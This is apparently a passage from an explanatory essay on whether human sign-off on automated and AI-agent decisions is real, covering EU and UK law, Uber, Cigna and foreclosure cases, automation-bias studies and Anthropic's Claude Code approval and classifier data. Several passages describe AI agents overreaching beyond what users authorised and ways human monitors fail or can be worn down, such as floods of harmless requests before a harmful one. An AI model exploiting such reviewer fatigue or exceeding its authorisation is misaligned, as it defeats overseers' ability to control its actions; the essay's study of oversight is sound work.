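Lawmakers and courts have also had to define a real human decision, mostly to protect people affected by automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention.

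An organisation can avoid Article 22 if a human makes the decision, so it may be tempted to add a token reviewer. Europe's data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines they first adopted in 2017. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's authority (AEPD), repeats their test, which requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. According to IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, Article 22 still applies when employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles.

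In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo explains. The decision may then count as automated even if an employee signs the loan refusal.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether humans had really made Uber's decisions to deactivate four drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that software had flagged the drivers and that two members of its risk team had made the final decision, under internal rules that required them to look at other facts as well. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court did not accept this for three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers. Uber had held a personal interview with the fourth driver before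 the decision, and the court found real human intervention plausible in that case. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, quotes the court's view that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". A firm therefore needs evidence of what its reviewer did in each case, as well as a written review procedure.

A much larger Uber case is less useful here because the Dutch data protection authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", in the words of CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), so it didn't have to decide how much intervention would have been enough. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automatic deactivations, after complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*) and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews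 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Since 5 February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions this way as long as they tell the person affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

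The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has drafted guidance on what "meaningful" requires. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision while she can still change the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system and its limits
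- take the relevant data into account

She has to do this for every decision. Spot checks don't count, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. The firm that reviews a random 5% of its small contracts would fail this test on the other 95%, however much it learned from the sample. The regulator's guidance on automated decisions isn't final, and ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report, still lists it as forthcoming.

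One person's review can be uneven, as a recruitment case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* shows. A tool marks job candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review them all, but he reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though he clicked on each one. A purchasing manager with the same colours would probably skim the green deals instead, and so approve a bad deal that the software had marked green.

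Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Effective oversight includes understanding a system's limits, staying aware of the risk of relying on it too much, and being able to override or stop it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

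None of these rules covers an ordinary order for pumps between two companies. The GDPR and the UK Act protect individuals, and the AI Act doesn't list purchasing as a high-risk use. Marta's bicycle sale is very unlikely to be covered either, because losing the chance to buy a used bicycle has little effect on a person's life. The rules start to matter when the counterparty is an individual with a lot at stake. The ICO gives the example of a lettings platform whose software decides who may rent a property, and it lists dynamic pricing among the practices that can have a significant effect. An agent that refuses tenants or sets their rent from a personal profile could therefore be covered. An agent that negotiates pay for an employer might fall under the AI Act as well, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that make decisions about the terms of people's work.

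Even where they apply, these rules protect the tenant or the driver, and give a firm no remedy when its own manager signs a bad deal. A firm can still use their criteria to check a manager's authority, training and information before she approves anything, whereas measuring how often she catches bad deals takes many deals. But she could meet all five of the ICO's criteria and still miss almost every bad deal, because none of them requires her to catch a particular share.

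### Three hard cases

**An expert can give real approval in five seconds.** Suppose a buyer has bought pumps for twenty years and knows that €200 is a normal price. Her screen shows the price, quantity and supplier, and confirms that the wording matches the firm's standard contract. Her approval is real because she would stop at €260 or at an unfamiliar supplier, but it is real only for what the screen shows. If a late delivery date appears only on page 12 of the contract, she can't respond to it in five seconds, so her approval of that date is a rubber stamp. Speed limits how much an approver can take in, but it doesn't show whether she would have reacted to a problem she saw.

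**A signer has no power to refuse.** He reads each contract carefully and recognises 60% of the bad ones. When he objects, his director passes the contract to a colleague, who signs it. His good judgement doesn't affect which contracts the firm approves. A catch rate should therefore count the deals the firm stopped or changed, not the objections raised. If the director acted on half of the signer's objections to bad contracts, the catch rate would be 30%. The same reasoning applies to Marta's "Confirm your sale?" button when the sale already binds her.

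Signers can also have a formal power to refuse that is hard to use in practice. A manager who has to write a two-page justification for each refusal, and nothing for an approval, will probably let doubtful deals through. To find out how much power its signers have, a firm could look up what happened after the last ten refusals. If there have been no refusals, it could ask the signers what they think would happen if they refused a deal.

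**A signer reads everything but can't judge it.** A new employee spends an hour on each contract. She doesn't know that an unlimited indemnity is dangerous or what waste collection should cost, so she rejects contracts that contain spelling mistakes. If good and bad deals are equally likely to contain them, her catch rate equals her false rejection rate, and her approval is a rubber stamp even though she is sincere. She could do worse than chance if the suppliers with the harshest terms employ the best lawyers, who make fewer spelling mistakes.

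If the firm judged its reviewers by time spent, she would look like the best of them. The European guidelines would exclude her for lack of competence. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she has formal authority without real authority, because she learns nothing from facts she can't interpret. More time won't help her, but she might be able to judge the price if the screen showed what the firm's other factories pay, and the indemnity if software marked it as a departure from the standard contract. The firm needs a different signer for problems that such comparisons wouldn't reveal.

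## Why reviewers stop checking, and how much they miss

A competent signer with the power to refuse can still approve a bad deal because she has stopped looking for one. Several of the reasons she stops looking get stronger as the agent improves, since a better agent sends her more good deals in a row.

### Habit and rare mistakes

After a few dozen harmless requests, saying yes becomes a habit, and a manager who recognises the screen presses the button before she has read the price. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this "approval fatigue" among users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. When Anthropic wrote the post, Claude Code by default asked permission before it ran a command or changed a file, and after a while users stopped paying close attention to what they approved.

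Even people who do look miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People stop searching once they feel they have looked long enough, and they feel this sooner when there is almost never anything to find.

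Some of those misses happened because people pressed the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people take back their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that allowing corrections helped much less with harder images that resembled airport luggage scans. The group also found that people raise fewer false alarms when the items they are looking for are rare. A manager who seldom sees a bad deal may likewise want stronger evidence before she objects, and so refuse fewer good deals too.

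The volunteers spent seconds on each image, so the 30% figure is not a reliable estimate for contracts. But if 2% of a firm's deals are bad, that rate is in the range where rarity affected the volunteers most.

### A system that is usually right

A reviewer can also notice a problem and assume the machine had a good reason for it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 professional recruiters AI help in judging job applications. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one, because they put in less effort.

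Expertise only partly protects people from accepting wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 45%.

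These causes look the same in the records but call for different remedies. A manager who approves out of habit never reads the renewal clause. One who expects nothing unusual stops reading on page three, before she reaches the clause. One who relies on the agent reads it but assumes the agent got something in return.

### Hurry, colleagues and consequences

Time limits how much a reviewer can read. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to research cited in *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025). At that rate, a manager with six minutes can read about 1,400 words, less than half of a 3,000-word contract. She can skim the rest, but people who read faster understand less, even when they are only looking for particular information.

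A second reviewer may not help as much as the firm expects. If two people each catch 60% of bad deals and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and their individual catch rates fall to 35%, they catch 58%, slightly less than one careful person. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000), a flight-simulation experiment, found that pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the automated system had failed to report, and just as likely to follow the system when it was wrong. In a firm, the second reviewer may be a program. The manager then assumes that the program checked the clauses, and whoever configured it assumes that the manager will read them.

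Approving a deal is often safer for the signer than refusing it. The supplier and the factory will want a refusal explained that afternoon, while the loss from a harmful clause may appear two years later, when someone else has her job. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), another flight-simulation experiment, found that people made fewer errors from over-relying on automation when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

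### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test of people who approve an AI agent's actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

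Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands through its classifier, a separate AI check that blocks actions it judges to be harmful. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
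| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little protection as a second check after the classifier. They refused about 15% of the commands it blocked, but only 5% of those it missed.

Refusals also fell as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Habit may explain the testers' decline, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had answered at least 50 prompts may have worked faster from the start or had different tasks.

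Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use, Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts, and since most prompts are probably harmless, that figure is a rough substitute. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, they refused dangerous ones about 11 percentage points more often overall. After 50 prompts the gap would be only 2 points, which is close to refusing at random.

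The classifier's false-alarm rate in the experiment is also unknown. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' work and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite their history. Similarly, an instruction to "renew" a contract doesn't clearly authorise the agent to accept a three-year commitment that the supplier has added.

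### Permissions and plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

That may be true, but the refusal rates alone can't establish it. Plans may deserve refusal more often than commands, because a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted, while most single commands are routine steps in work the user has already requested. Refusing a plan may also be a normal way to ask for changes before work begins. To compare people's attention, someone would have to plant equally serious faults in plans and in commands and count how many people noticed.

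Many users have gone further than careless approval and turned off some or all approval requests. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The same could happen at a firm if busy managers kept asking to raise the review threshold so that fewer deals needed their approval.

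### What the experiment means for deals

The testers weren't protecting their own projects, so a dangerous command couldn't harm anything they cared about. A manager who will have to work under a contract may check it more carefully. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also examined real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This makes it less likely that the artificial setting explains the whole result. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

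Commands and contracts differ too. The planted commands were clearly dangerous to someone who understood them, and each fitted in one prompt. A harmful clause may be harder to catch because it looks ordinary or is on a page that the signer doesn't open. A wrong price may be easier to catch, especially if the screen shows what the firm's other factories pay. Purchasing managers also face fewer interruptions than programmers, who may answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, often in the middle of other work. That difference would be smaller for a manager who approves forty contracts before lunch than for one who approves four or five a day.

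Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The vendor ran the sessions, but Anthropic decided what to publish. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmations don't keep people safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's separate claims about resisting prompt injection.

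The 13.6% shows how poor review can become while people still answer every question, but it is not an estimate of how many bad deals a manager would catch. In the earlier example of the firm with 1,000 contracts, a reviewer who wrongly refused 2% of good deals had to catch about a quarter of the bad ones to be worth her cost. A manager who performed like these testers would lose the firm money on contracts of any size.

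### Foreclosure papers signed in bulk

Institutions had the same problem long before AI agents. In many US states, a lender has to go to court to take a home from a borrower who has stopped paying. To win without a trial, it usually files an affidavit, a sworn statement of who holds the loan and how much the borrower owes. The signer must know the facts from the lender's records and swear to them before a notary.

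Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified in a December 2009 deposition that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which leaves about one minute for each in a month of 21 eight-hour days. He did not read the affidavits in full or check the attached papers, and he did not sign in front of the notary. Other large lenders had similar practices, which newspapers called "robo-signing". In *Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bradbury* (2011), Maine's highest court upheld a finding that one of Stephan's affidavits had been submitted in bad faith.

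The lenders argued that the faults were mostly procedural, because the borrowers were behind on their payments. Federal regulators partly supported them in the *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), which covered about 2,800 files from 14 mortgage companies. The borrowers in those files were seriously behind, but a small number of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was bankrupt or was legally protected as a member of the armed forces. The regulators also warned that their review might have missed wrongly recorded payments and unreasonable fees. In 2012, five of the largest mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states that also covered other abuses.

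The clearest cause here is time pressure from the employer. Nobody can verify a loan file in a minute, however alert. Responsibility was also divided, since other employees had prepared the figures, Stephan relied on them, and the courts relied on his oath. Most borrowers never contested their cases, so for years the signers faced almost no penalty for swearing to papers they hadn't checked.

A high share of correct papers does not show that anyone checked them, just as a high approval rate does not show that anyone checked the deals. Someone had to read the files to find the few families who should have kept their homes.

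### 1.2 seconds per claim

At the health insurer Cigna, doctors signed off on software recommendations to refuse payment for patients' claims. Laws in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and the insurer's coverage policy, and to use medical judgement.

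Cigna's PXDX system compared each treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and sent the mismatches to a doctor. Internal documents obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum show that Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. Former employees told the reporters that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patient files.

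Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed the system, said that manual review would have required many more doctors. Processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so before PXDX Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay these claims.

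Cigna disputes this account. It describes PXDX as simple code matching for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, applied after treatment. The company says that 94% of the claims in the process are paid automatically, that doctors review the mismatches, and that they have no incentive to deny claims. The automatically paid claims never reach a doctor, so the 94% figure doesn't show what doctors did with the rest. Cigna declined to answer ProPublica's detailed questions about that.

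Patients sued in 2023. Cigna argued that it had met the requirement for a doctor's decision because its doctors used the software. In March 2025 a federal judge in California called this reading of the health plans an abuse of discretion, because it let software decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The ruling let part of the case continue without deciding who was right, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). In August 2026 the parties were still questioning witnesses and had not yet argued over whether the case could proceed as a class action, as their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows. A second class action over PXDX is under way in Connecticut.

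If the documents are accurate, fatigue explains very little of this case, because the procedure left doctors no time to read even the first denial. One former Cigna doctor described signing 50 in ten seconds. The process was designed to rely on the software. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many PXDX cases they had handled, which made their speed visible.

Mistakes were less visible because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. In a separate Cigna process for approving older patients' treatment in advance, people appealed about a fifth of refusals and won about 80% of those appeals, according to a congressional letter that ProPublica reported. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the 80% figure may not hold for all refusals. A reviewer who hears only about appeals therefore can't learn how often she makes mistakes.

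### Search warrants in three minutes

A US police officer who wants a search warrant must give a judge a sworn statement. The judge must decide independently whether the facts show probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for believing that the search will find evidence of a crime. Utah handles most of these requests electronically, and its system records when a judge opens each request and when the judge decides.

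De Figueiredo and colleagues analysed 33,465 warrant applications from March 2017 to January 2020. The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds, and about one in ten took a minute or less. Excluding requests that officers withdrew, judges approved 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time, no-knock search based on a statement of nearly 2,700 words. Reading it all in that time would have required about 15 times the normal reading speed. Another judge spent 39 seconds on a warrant to seize "a rose gold iPhone" that didn't name the phone's owner or say where it was.

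The typical review is harder to criticize than these examples. Among applications that judges approved within a minute, the median statement had about 1,000 words. About 440 of those set out the facts, and the rest included standard wording and the officer's qualifications. Other statements were of similar length. At 238 words a minute, a judge could read 440 words in under two minutes and still have time to decide within the median review time. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not fully read at least half of the approved applications, but some of those judges may have read the facts and skipped only the standard wording.

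The researchers also had no measure of how many applications deserved approval. Officers learn what judges will accept, so most requests may be sound. The researchers read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found several with weak or overly broad grounds, but they expected most approvals to be justified. They reject the idea that the whole system is a rubber stamp, partly because some judges approve nearly everything while colleagues in the same district approve less than 80%.

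Utah's courts dispute the data and the method. In KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), they said they had pointed out errors almost a year before publication, and that judges spend about 12 minutes on each warrant on average. Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing a mean with a median. A few very long reviews raise the mean but barely affect the median. The study's mean was about 9 minutes, even after the researchers removed 17 reviews that lasted more than 60 hours. A mean of 12 minutes could therefore be correct even if half of all reviews took three minutes or less.

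Judges took a median of 6 minutes and 54 seconds to refuse an application, but 2 minutes and 50 seconds to approve one. In principle, refusing should be quicker, because a judge can stop at the first missing requirement but has to check all of them before approving. De Figueiredo and colleagues think that judges start out expecting to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong. Habit and rarity would produce this pattern. Judges were also about 13 seconds faster for each year on the bench, although experience may simply make them more efficient.

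There were other causes. Judges on warrant duty also handle bail decisions and protective orders, sometimes late at night. They hear only from the police, and a wrong approval often has no consequences in court, because prosecutors may still use the evidence if the officers relied on the warrant in good faith.

The electronic system probably didn't cause the hurry. In a study published in 1985, 84 warrant proceedings had a median length of 2 minutes and 12 seconds.

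### How a negotiated deal differs

None of these cases can show how much each cause contributed, because several were at work at once. But they suggest that a firm should find out whether its signers have enough time to check before it blames inattention. The foreclosure signers and, on ProPublica's account, Cigna's doctors could not have checked properly at that speed. The Utah judges usually had time to read the essential facts, so habit and expectation are more plausible causes there.

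Like all of these signers, a manager who approves supplier contracts depends on an account that someone else prepared, and the person or program that prepared it is usually seeking approval. Officers told de Figueiredo and colleagues that they sometimes held back an application until a more favourable judge came on duty. A firm with two signers faces the same risk if an agent that aims to close deals can choose which one receives the request.

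The largest difference is who suffers from a careless signature. In those cases, a homeowner lost the house, a patient or doctor went unpaid, or the police came to a stranger's door, while the signer's own institution lost little at first. When a manager approves a bad contract, her own firm bears the loss. So the firm has a stronger reason to notice its losses than Cigna or the foreclosing lenders had, but the manager may not share that reason if nobody traces the loss to her.

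Contracts also vary more than vitamin tests or standard affidavits, which may keep a signer alert. But they vary much less when a firm is renewing 900 small contracts on nearly identical terms. And while a patient can appeal and a defendant can challenge a search, a firm usually can't get out of a contract by arguing that its manager didn't read it.

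## Keeping human review effective, or replacing it

A firm whose signers approve deals without checking them can change how the signers work, or it can have software do the checking. Researchers have tested few of these changes on people who approve contracts. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, laboratory tasks and studies of people who supervise other kinds of AI agents.

### Fewer and larger decisions

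Suppose 30 of the firm's small contracts come up for renewal with the same new wording. A manager who spends an hour on each reads the same clauses 30 times. She could instead spend three hours on the shared wording and have software confirm that each contract matches it. If she finds 60% of the remaining problems in each hour, she finds about 94% of all the problems in three hours and saves 27 hours. But any problem she misses is then in all 30 contracts, and if it costs the firm €2,000 per contract, the total loss is €60,000.

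Combining decisions works less well when people have to write rules for actions they haven't seen yet. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI agent sometimes tried to do more than it should. Some participants were asked to approve each action. Others wrote a permission policy in advance and saw only the actions that the policy referred back to them. Among the first 94 participants, the share of overreach blocked was 25 percentage points lower for those who wrote policies. Only 16 of the 94 did so, but a larger sample gave a similar result.

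People asked to approve each action refused about 60% of the overreaching ones, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Catch rates evidently depend heavily on the setting, so a firm can't assume its own reviewers will match the rate from someone else's experiment.

### Making the signer think first

Before she sees the agent's deal, the manager could write down what she expects to pay for waste collection and how long she is willing to commit. If she wrote "€2,800, 12 months", she has a reason to pause before approving a 36-month commitment.

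There is some evidence that people make more mistakes when they see a wrong AI suggestion than when they work alone. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made decisions about tutoring. On questions where the AI was wrong, tutors who saw only its answer got 66% wrong, and the online participants 76%. People who saw no suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes on these questions.

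But a first answer can also make people stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases, from only 27 people, in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants who had been more confident were less likely to switch, even after the researchers accounted for who was right. A manager who is sure that €2,800 is the going rate may refuse a fair offer of €3,000.

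Recording the reviewer's first answer also helps the firm measure how well she reviews. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person and an AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. When they disagree at first, the firm can count how often the reviewer gives up a correct view for a wrong recommendation, and how often she keeps a wrong view despite a correct recommendation.

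A related remedy is to ask reviewers for **written reasons**. Designers call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt the habit of accepting whatever appears on the screen. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes work by Buçinca and colleagues in which these steps reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, though participants found the most effective ones frustrating.

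The effect doesn't always appear. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people used AI recommendations to judge the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, and those may be the people a firm most wants to slow down.

Written reasons are also easy to fake. A manager can paste "terms standard, price competitive" into forty forms, or have a language model write forty different versions. Answers that can be checked are harder to fake. If the form requires the last day to cancel, she has to find the renewal clause, and software can compare her answer with the contract. This might take a minute, but it tests only the clauses that the firm thought to ask about.

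### A second reviewer, more time and a safer default

Under the earlier assumptions, adding a second reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's raises the catch rate from 60% to 84%, but so does giving the first reviewer a second hour. A second reviewer is therefore worth hiring mainly for knowledge the first lacks, such as whether the factory is likely to close.

Hospitals have used double checks for decades, with mixed results. In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check most of these doses, but the second nurse almost never worked independently. The first nurse had usually told the second what answer to expect. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. A firm should therefore hide the first signer's answer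 from the second, although it must then pay both to read the whole contract.

**Protected time** helps reviewers who are too busy to review carefully, a problem that motivation can't fix. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, observes in Hindi's *Green* (2025) that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. The approval software could release only a few contracts a day, during hours when the manager has no meetings.

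A daily cap would also help against a supplier that tries to wear the reviewer down. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. A supplier's agent might, for example, send twenty harmless amendments before a harmful one. But some reviewers will spend the time a cap frees up on other work. The cap also lengthens the queue, so the firm must hire another reviewer or let more small deals go through unread.

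**Refusal as the default** means that a deal fails if nobody answers in time. This prevents silence from binding the firm, but it can be expensive. Suppose five of the 100 large contracts expire unread each year and the suppliers won't reopen them. On average, 4.9 of those are good deals that would each have earned the firm €10,000, and 0.1 are bad deals that would have cost it €4,000 in total. The firm's net loss is about €45,000 a year.

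The default makes more sense for a contract with an unlimited indemnity, where approving it unread risks far more than the firm could gain. For ordinary deals, the software could pass the request to a deputy a few hours before it expires. The rule is meant to prevent approval without review, but without this step a manager with ten minutes left may approve a €200,000 contract unread just to save it.

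**Personal accountability** gives the signer a reason to examine the deal. The flight-simulator experiments suggest that it works best when people expect to answer for their accuracy. But even a careful reviewer who catches 60% of bad deals lets through eight out of 20. If the firm punishes her for each one, she will protect herself by refusing more good deals. The firm should record both the bad deals she approves and the good ones she refuses, and ask whether she could have seen the problem on her screen.

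*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the reviewer should not benefit from the approval. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's savings is a poor judge of a cheap three-year contract, however accountable she is. The paper also suggests rotating people between tasks to prevent fatigue, although a newcomer may know less about what waste collection should cost.

### Planting bad deals

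None of these remedies shows the firm whether its signers catch anything. Airports have the same problem, because real weapons in luggage are rare. Their screening software can add the image of a gun or a knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Once the screener has decided, a message reveals that the image was false, and the airport records hits and misses.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing human reviewers at banks that use AI agents. The system occasionally shows the reviewer a proposal with a material error and blocks that proposal from taking effect. A firm can test the people who review its contracts in the same way.

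Suppose the firm plants 20 bad deals over a year. A reviewer with a 60% catch rate would refuse about 12 of them on average, while someone who refuses 3% of deals at random would refuse fewer than one and has a 2% chance of refusing three or more. Twenty cases are enough to identify a reviewer who approves nearly everything without checking, but too few to measure a good reviewer's catch rate precisely. If she refuses 12, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

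Testing the reviewer with 20 planted deals, at an hour each, costs a modest €1,200 of her time, plus the cost of writing them. The firm should plant both wrong prices and harmful clauses to measure the catch rate for each. It could also plant some deals early in the day and others after a long run of approvals, to see whether her attention fades.

The planted deals must not bind anyone. The safest method is to copy an old contract, change one term, invent a supplier's name and show the result only to the manager. Her answer goes to a test record, and the signing software rejects any file with a test number, in case someone sends one there by mistake. The agent must never negotiate a deliberately bad deal with a real supplier. That would deceive the supplier and waste its time, and a careless "agreed" could create a contract.

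An invented supplier may give the test away, since a manager knows most of the companies she buys from. But if the test names a real supplier, she may call it to complain about a clause it never requested, or think worse of it afterwards. The software should reveal the test as soon as she decides or clicks to contact the supplier. If the test deal stands in for a pending one, the software should then show her the real one immediately so that the supplier doesn't wait.

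Deceiving the signer is harder to avoid, but the firm can tell its staff that tests take place without saying when, as airports do. Hsu and colleagues also call for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. Without these, staff have good reason to warn each other when a test is under way.

A high score on planted bad deals doesn't guarantee good review of real ones. Whoever writes the tests will tend to plant mistakes the firm already understands, such as a price with an extra zero, while a supplier's lawyer may write something subtler. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether tests for complacency predict how people handle unusual cases in practice. A manager who refuses everything would also score well, so the firm has to check her refusals of real deals too.

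### What approval records can prove

Hsu and colleagues want banks to classify an agent by the evidence of how people review its actions. In their draft scheme, an agent is at the second of five autonomy levels, counting from zero, if a person approves every material action. But if the records show that the person approves reflexively, the bank must classify the agent one level higher, as a system that runs by itself and asks for help when unsure. This rule applies "notwithstanding the software's configuration".

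The scheme relies on several measures, and each has weaknesses.

| Measure | What it may reveal | How it can mislead | How a signer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to approval | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the terms | An expert can judge a standard order in seconds | Leave the contract open during lunch |
| Edits | Whether she changes what the agent proposes | Many edits may only mean that the agent drafts badly | Correct a comma in each contract |
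| Refusals | Whether she ever says no | Refusals fall when the agent improves | Refuse a few unimportant deals |
| Sampled quality | What an expert finds in deals she approved | A small sample may contain no bad deals | Take more care when she knows a sample is due |
| Habituation tests | Whether she catches planted mistakes | Planted mistakes may be easier than real ones | Learn what the tests look like |

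The refusal rate also counts good and bad refusals together. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, counts them separately, as "corrective" and "detrimental" overrides.

Hsu and colleagues also record whether the screen showed the specific thing an action would affect and the action's consequences. This record is easy to verify and hard for a signer to fake, but it shows only that the signer could have seen the problem.

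Banks have a motive to make these records look good, as the draft acknowledges. Nobody yet knows which patterns in approval records indicate careful review, or where to set the minimum in each field. For now, the figures are most useful together. For example, a manager who approves deals in four seconds, never edits them and refuses only one in 20 planted deals is very unlikely to be reviewing them carefully.

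### The case for an automatic reviewer

Software can check a contract for a fraction of what a manager costs. At €0.10 per check, checking the 900 small contracts would cost €90 a year instead of €54,000. The software also doesn't become less thorough towards the end of a long contract or after hundreds of contracts. In the direct comparison with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

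Software can also improve faster than a department of signers. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack its classifier, then revised the classifier in response. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised version caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A firm that finds its managers overlooking automatic renewals has to retrain each of them, and the training may not last.

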